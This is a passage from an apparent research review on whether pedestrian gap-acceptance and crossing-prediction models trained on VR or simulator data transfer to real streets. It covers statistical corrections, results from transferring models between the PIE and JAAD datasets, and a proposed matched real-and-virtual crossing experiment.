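A difference of −2.1 is large. A person who would take a certain 3 s gap half of the time on the track would take it about 11% of the time in a headset. The correction removes this error for medium gaps at 30 km/h but leaves an error of about 1.0 at both ends.

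The effect of an error of 1.0 depends on the true acceptance rate. If people on the track accept 95% of 4.4 s gaps, the corrected model would predict 87%, so it would predict that 13% of people wait when only 5% do. If people on the track accept 2% of 1.6 s gaps, the corrected model would predict 5%. A car that relied on it would too often fail to anticipate people who take long gaps, and would brake too often for people who were going to let it pass.

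On the track, each extra second of gap raised the log-odds of acceptance by about 3.7, so an error of 1.0 in the log-odds is equivalent to misjudging the gap by about a quarter of a second. This is less than the 0.4 s by which headset users set off late. But most of the disagreement between people falls within a range of gap lengths about one second wide, and an error of this size changes many predictions in that range.

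A better correction would change with the gap. At 30 km/h the difference grows by about 0.73 for every extra second of gap, so adding 2.1 + 0.73 × (gap − 3) would remove it. At 50 km/h the numbers would be 1.3 and 0.15. Correcting for two speeds therefore takes four numbers, and nobody knows how many more darkness, rain or a wider lane would require. The CAVE would be even harder to correct. At 50 km/h its users were more willing than people on the track to take small gaps (+1.0) and less willing to take large ones (−0.7), so any constant correction would have the wrong sign for some gaps.

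These estimates are uncertain, with standard errors from 0.6 to 1.3. Only two of the six headset differences, those for medium and large gaps at 30 km/h, are significant at Schneider and colleagues' corrected threshold, and a constant difference of −1.7 lies within one and a half standard errors of all six. The best estimates suggest that the correction depends on the situation, but 30 people in each setting are too few to confirm this. Halving the standard errors would take about 120 people per setting, so testing whether a simple correction is enough requires much more real data than applying one.

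### How well models move between real datasets

Developers usually train and test a crossing predictor on different parts of the same dataset. A model trained in a simulator will look poor next to one tested this way. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on real pedestrians from somewhere else, because that model also has to cope with new streets and new people.

Models trained on real data also transfer badly to other datasets. Gesnouin and colleagues (2022), cited in *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026), trained crossing predictors on one dataset, tested them on another and found substantial overfitting. More recent results are no better. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) retrained five published predictors on PIE and built a new one around a vision-language model. Each predictor forecast whether the pedestrian would cross 1, 2, 3 or 4 s later. Vinkestijn and You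 then tested all of them on JAAD, where they set only the threshold between "yes" and "no" and, for combined models, the weight of each part.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for three predictors. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model, trained on PIE | PIE, 2 s ahead | JAAD, 2 s ahead | PIE, 4 s ahead | JAAD, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP (positions and car speed) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
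| PVIM (also the relation between pedestrian and car) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| GLANCE-LT, vision-language model alone | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

TrEP and PVIM perform excellently on PIE but close to chance on JAAD. GLANCE-LT's performance drops less, but its lead is uncertain because JAAD has only 59 test cases at 4 s, about 20 of them crossers. With so few cases, chance alone shifts an AUC by roughly 0.08 in either direction. At 4 s on JAAD, no model's F1 score exceeded 0.51, the score from always predicting "crossing".

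JAAD's larger share of crossers (34% to 50%, against 27% to 28% in PIE) can't explain the fall in AUC by itself, because the AUC doesn't depend on that share or on the threshold. Estimated car speeds are also an unlikely cause. JAAD has no numerical speeds, so Vinkestijn and You estimated them from the video, but TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated and with recorded speeds. The remaining explanations are differences in situations and behaviour between the two datasets.

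Differences in driver behaviour may partly explain why a model fails to generalise. On PIE, a version of GLANCE-LT whose instructions mentioned only the car's speed had an AUC of 0.87 at 2 s and 0.75 at 4 s, against 0.86 and 0.78 with all seven of its cues. Drivers slow down for red lights and for people who look about to cross, so a model can do well by relying on the driver's reactions. Drivers in Kremenchuk may yield less readily than those in Toronto, and the model would then fail even if pedestrians behaved alike. Automated vehicles add a further difficulty, because their speed depends on their own earlier predictions.

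Landry and Akhloufi tried to get round the problem by training on PIE and JAAD together. Their model, TrajFusionNet+, combines the pedestrian's past and predicted path, images of the scene and a graph that links the pedestrian to the road, the pavement and nearby vehicles. They had to leave out car speed because JAAD has no figures for it. They also tested the model without speed on each dataset separately, so the drop in performance from leaving out speed can be separated from the drop from combining the datasets.

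| Training | PIE F1 | PIE AUC | JAAD F1 | JAAD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each dataset separately, with car speed | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| each dataset separately, without speed | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| both datasets together, without speed | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Landry and Akhloufi attribute part of the drop in performance to the missing speed and suspect that overfitting caused the rest. On PIE, the missing speed accounts for more than half of the drop. The remainder is still surprising because joint training used more pedestrians, yet the model did worse on both datasets. Other predictors' performance dropped more. One by Yang and colleagues predicted "crossing" for every pedestrian in JAAD, though only 20% of them crossed.

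TrajFusionNet+ probably beats its predecessor, TrajFusionNet, by less on PIE than the published table shows. All five of TrajFusionNet's PIE scores in the table are identical to those of another model, PCPA, which looks like a copying error. The combined scores imply that TrajFusionNet's accuracy on PIE was about 84%, not the printed 81%.

Pooling data can also help. In the headset experiment in Germany and Japan, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on data from both countries and reduced the average error of its path forecasts from 0.79 to 0.73 m. Both groups crossed the same virtual street, and the computer logged the same variables in the same units, whereas PIE and JAAD differ in country, weather, traffic and the way they record speed. This suggests that matching inputs and situations matter more than the number of pedestrians, although the tasks are too different to prove it.

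### Five conditions that researchers can test

None of the studies described so far varied the conditions for transfer one at a time, so the five conditions below are hypotheses. Each has some evidence behind it and is followed by a test that could refute it.

A model should transfer better when both sources supply the same inputs, in the same units and with similar errors. Limiting a model to shared inputs can lower its accuracy, though, and TrajFusionNet+ lost six points of F1 on PIE without car speed. To test whether similar errors matter, researchers could add camera-like errors to headset logs and train one model on the degraded logs and another on the exact ones. If both do equally well on real video, the errors in the inputs don't matter. In the experiment with simulated joints, training on exact joint positions made predictions on real video worse, which suggests that the errors do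 matter.

Errors should also concentrate in situations that were rare or absent in the simulator. Researchers can check this by counting, for each real encounter, how many virtual ones had a similar gap, speed and road, and then plotting the model's error against that count. Mukoya and colleagues' results fit this, since extra training on close virtual encounters improved forecasts of close real ones and worsened the rest. Some of the missing situations are predictable. The cars in the German and Japanese experiment never drove faster than 30 km/h. Riaz and colleagues list behaviours that their simulated pedestrians lack, including exchanging glances with drivers, negotiating with each other and deciding as a group, so a model trained on them has no examples of a family crossing together.

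If a simulator has relative validity, a simple correction should be enough, because researchers can stretch or shift its predictions to fit the street. In both Germany and Japan, people accepted shorter gaps after letting several pass. The accepted gaps levelled off after about five, at 5.4 to 5.8 s in Germany and 5.8 to 6.2 s in Japan, so adding 0.4 s to the German range gives the Japanese one. Both groups wore headsets, so this example shows that such a shift can be simple but doesn't test one between simulator and street.

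If a model ranks situations in the wrong order, stretching or shifting its predictions won't correct the ranking. At Alcalá, Martín Serrano and colleagues found that the light signal influenced people more in the headset than at the real crosswalk, so a model trained on the headset data would rank hard braking with a light too high. Researchers can detect such reversals by fitting the correction twice, once with a single number for all situations and once with a separate number for each, and comparing the two on new real data.

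Developers will need some real decisions in any case, and statistics gives an idea of how many. If n people each make one decision in similar situations and a share p of them cross, the uncertainty of the log-odds is roughly:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

If 50% of 100 people accept the gap, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2, small enough to correct a difference of 2.1. If only 5% accept it, the standard error is 0.46, and reducing it to 0.2 takes about 530 people. Correcting a model therefore takes more real observations for the risky decisions that researchers built the simulators to record than for everyday ones. Researchers need to test whether a correction based on about a hundred decisions stays accurate for other people on other days.

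The last condition is that the test data should include nobody who appears in the training data, a rule that Li and colleagues followed. Zhang and colleagues' path forecasts appeared more accurate when this rule was broken. On the Japanese data, their neural network had an average error of 0.67 m when they divided the data by trial, so that the same people appeared in both sets, and 0.84 m when they divided it by person. On the German data, the error rose from 0.69 to 0.74 m.

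In their results, a network trained on German data and tested on Japanese data had an error of 0.95 m under one way of dividing the data and 1.21 m under the other, although no participant could appear in both the training and test data under either. The difference must come from which part of the German data the network was trained on or from chance in training. A fair comparison needs at least several training runs per model.

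### One street, filmed and rebuilt

A decisive experiment would train prediction models separately on real video and virtual-reality recordings of the same crossing, then test them all on the same real pedestrians. Martín Serrano and colleagues built a matched real and virtual crossing at Alcalá, and Angulo and colleagues built one in Virginia, but both groups only compared behaviour in the two settings.

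Researchers would film a mid-block unsignalised crossing for several weeks with fixed, calibrated cameras, which give the positions of people and cars in metres. They would record everyone who stops at the kerb, including those who give up and walk on. They would build a virtual copy of the crossing and show participants the gaps and speeds that the cameras had recorded, so that the mix of situations is the same in both settings. The virtual cars would have to give way as often as the filmed drivers did, which a rule fitted to the film could achieve.

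The participants should be similar in age to the filmed pedestrians, and some could be people who already use the crossing. Each should cross only a few times. Martín Serrano and colleagues recommend letting participants walk around the virtual scene and do practice trials with moving traffic that do not count towards the results. They also suggest matching the brightness of a virtual light signal to the real one, which matters if the experiment includes automated vehicles with displays.

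All models would receive the same inputs, such as gap, speed, waiting time and position in metres, so the appearance of the pictures would not affect the comparison. Researchers would train the models on different data, with the number of real decisions increasing from 25 to 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800.

| Training data | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| virtual crossings only | behaviour in the headset transfers without correction |
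| virtual crossings, plus one number estimated from n real decisions | a constant correction is enough |
| virtual crossings, then n real decisions | virtual data remain useful once real data exist |
| n real decisions only | the score that the other models have to beat |
| scripted pedestrians, then n real decisions | any extra examples help, whether or not people produced them |
| another real dataset, then n real decisions | existing video does the same job as a headset |

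The most informative comparison would be between a model trained on virtual crossings plus n real decisions and a model trained on n real decisions alone, with the accuracy of each plotted as n grows. If the first model predicts as well with 50 real decisions as the second does with 200, the virtual recordings have replaced 150 real ones. If the curves meet at n = 100, virtual data are worth collecting only for streets or vehicles where nobody can film 100 decisions. If the first model's curve starts higher and later falls below the second's, that would mean the model learned patterns specific to virtual reality that the real data did not remove.

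The test set has to be large. With 47 test crossings, as many as Kalatian and Farooq found in PIE, a model that is right 85% of the time could easily score between 75% and 95%. With 1,000 decisions, the range narrows to 83–87%. Adding 800 decisions for training brings the total to 1,800, about twelve times the 153 pedestrians in the Virginia comparison. The test decisions should come from days not used for training. Researchers should score the predicted probabilities as well as the yes-or-no answers, because a model can be right about most people and still predict that 13% will wait when 5% do.

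Data from one street cannot show whether a correction works on others, so researchers would also film a second street with faster traffic and rebuild it in virtual reality. They would apply the first street's correction there without refitting it to the new real data. If the estimates from the Munich track are right, a correction set at 30 km/h would leave errors of 0.6 to 1.0 in log-odds at 50 km/h. If driverless taxis use the second street, the same cameras could record how people respond to cars with and without a driver, and the headset version could include both.

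Near misses would still be the weak point, because weeks of film at one crossing might contain only a handful, too few to train or test a model. Researchers would have to pool film from many streets to check the model's predictions of near misses.
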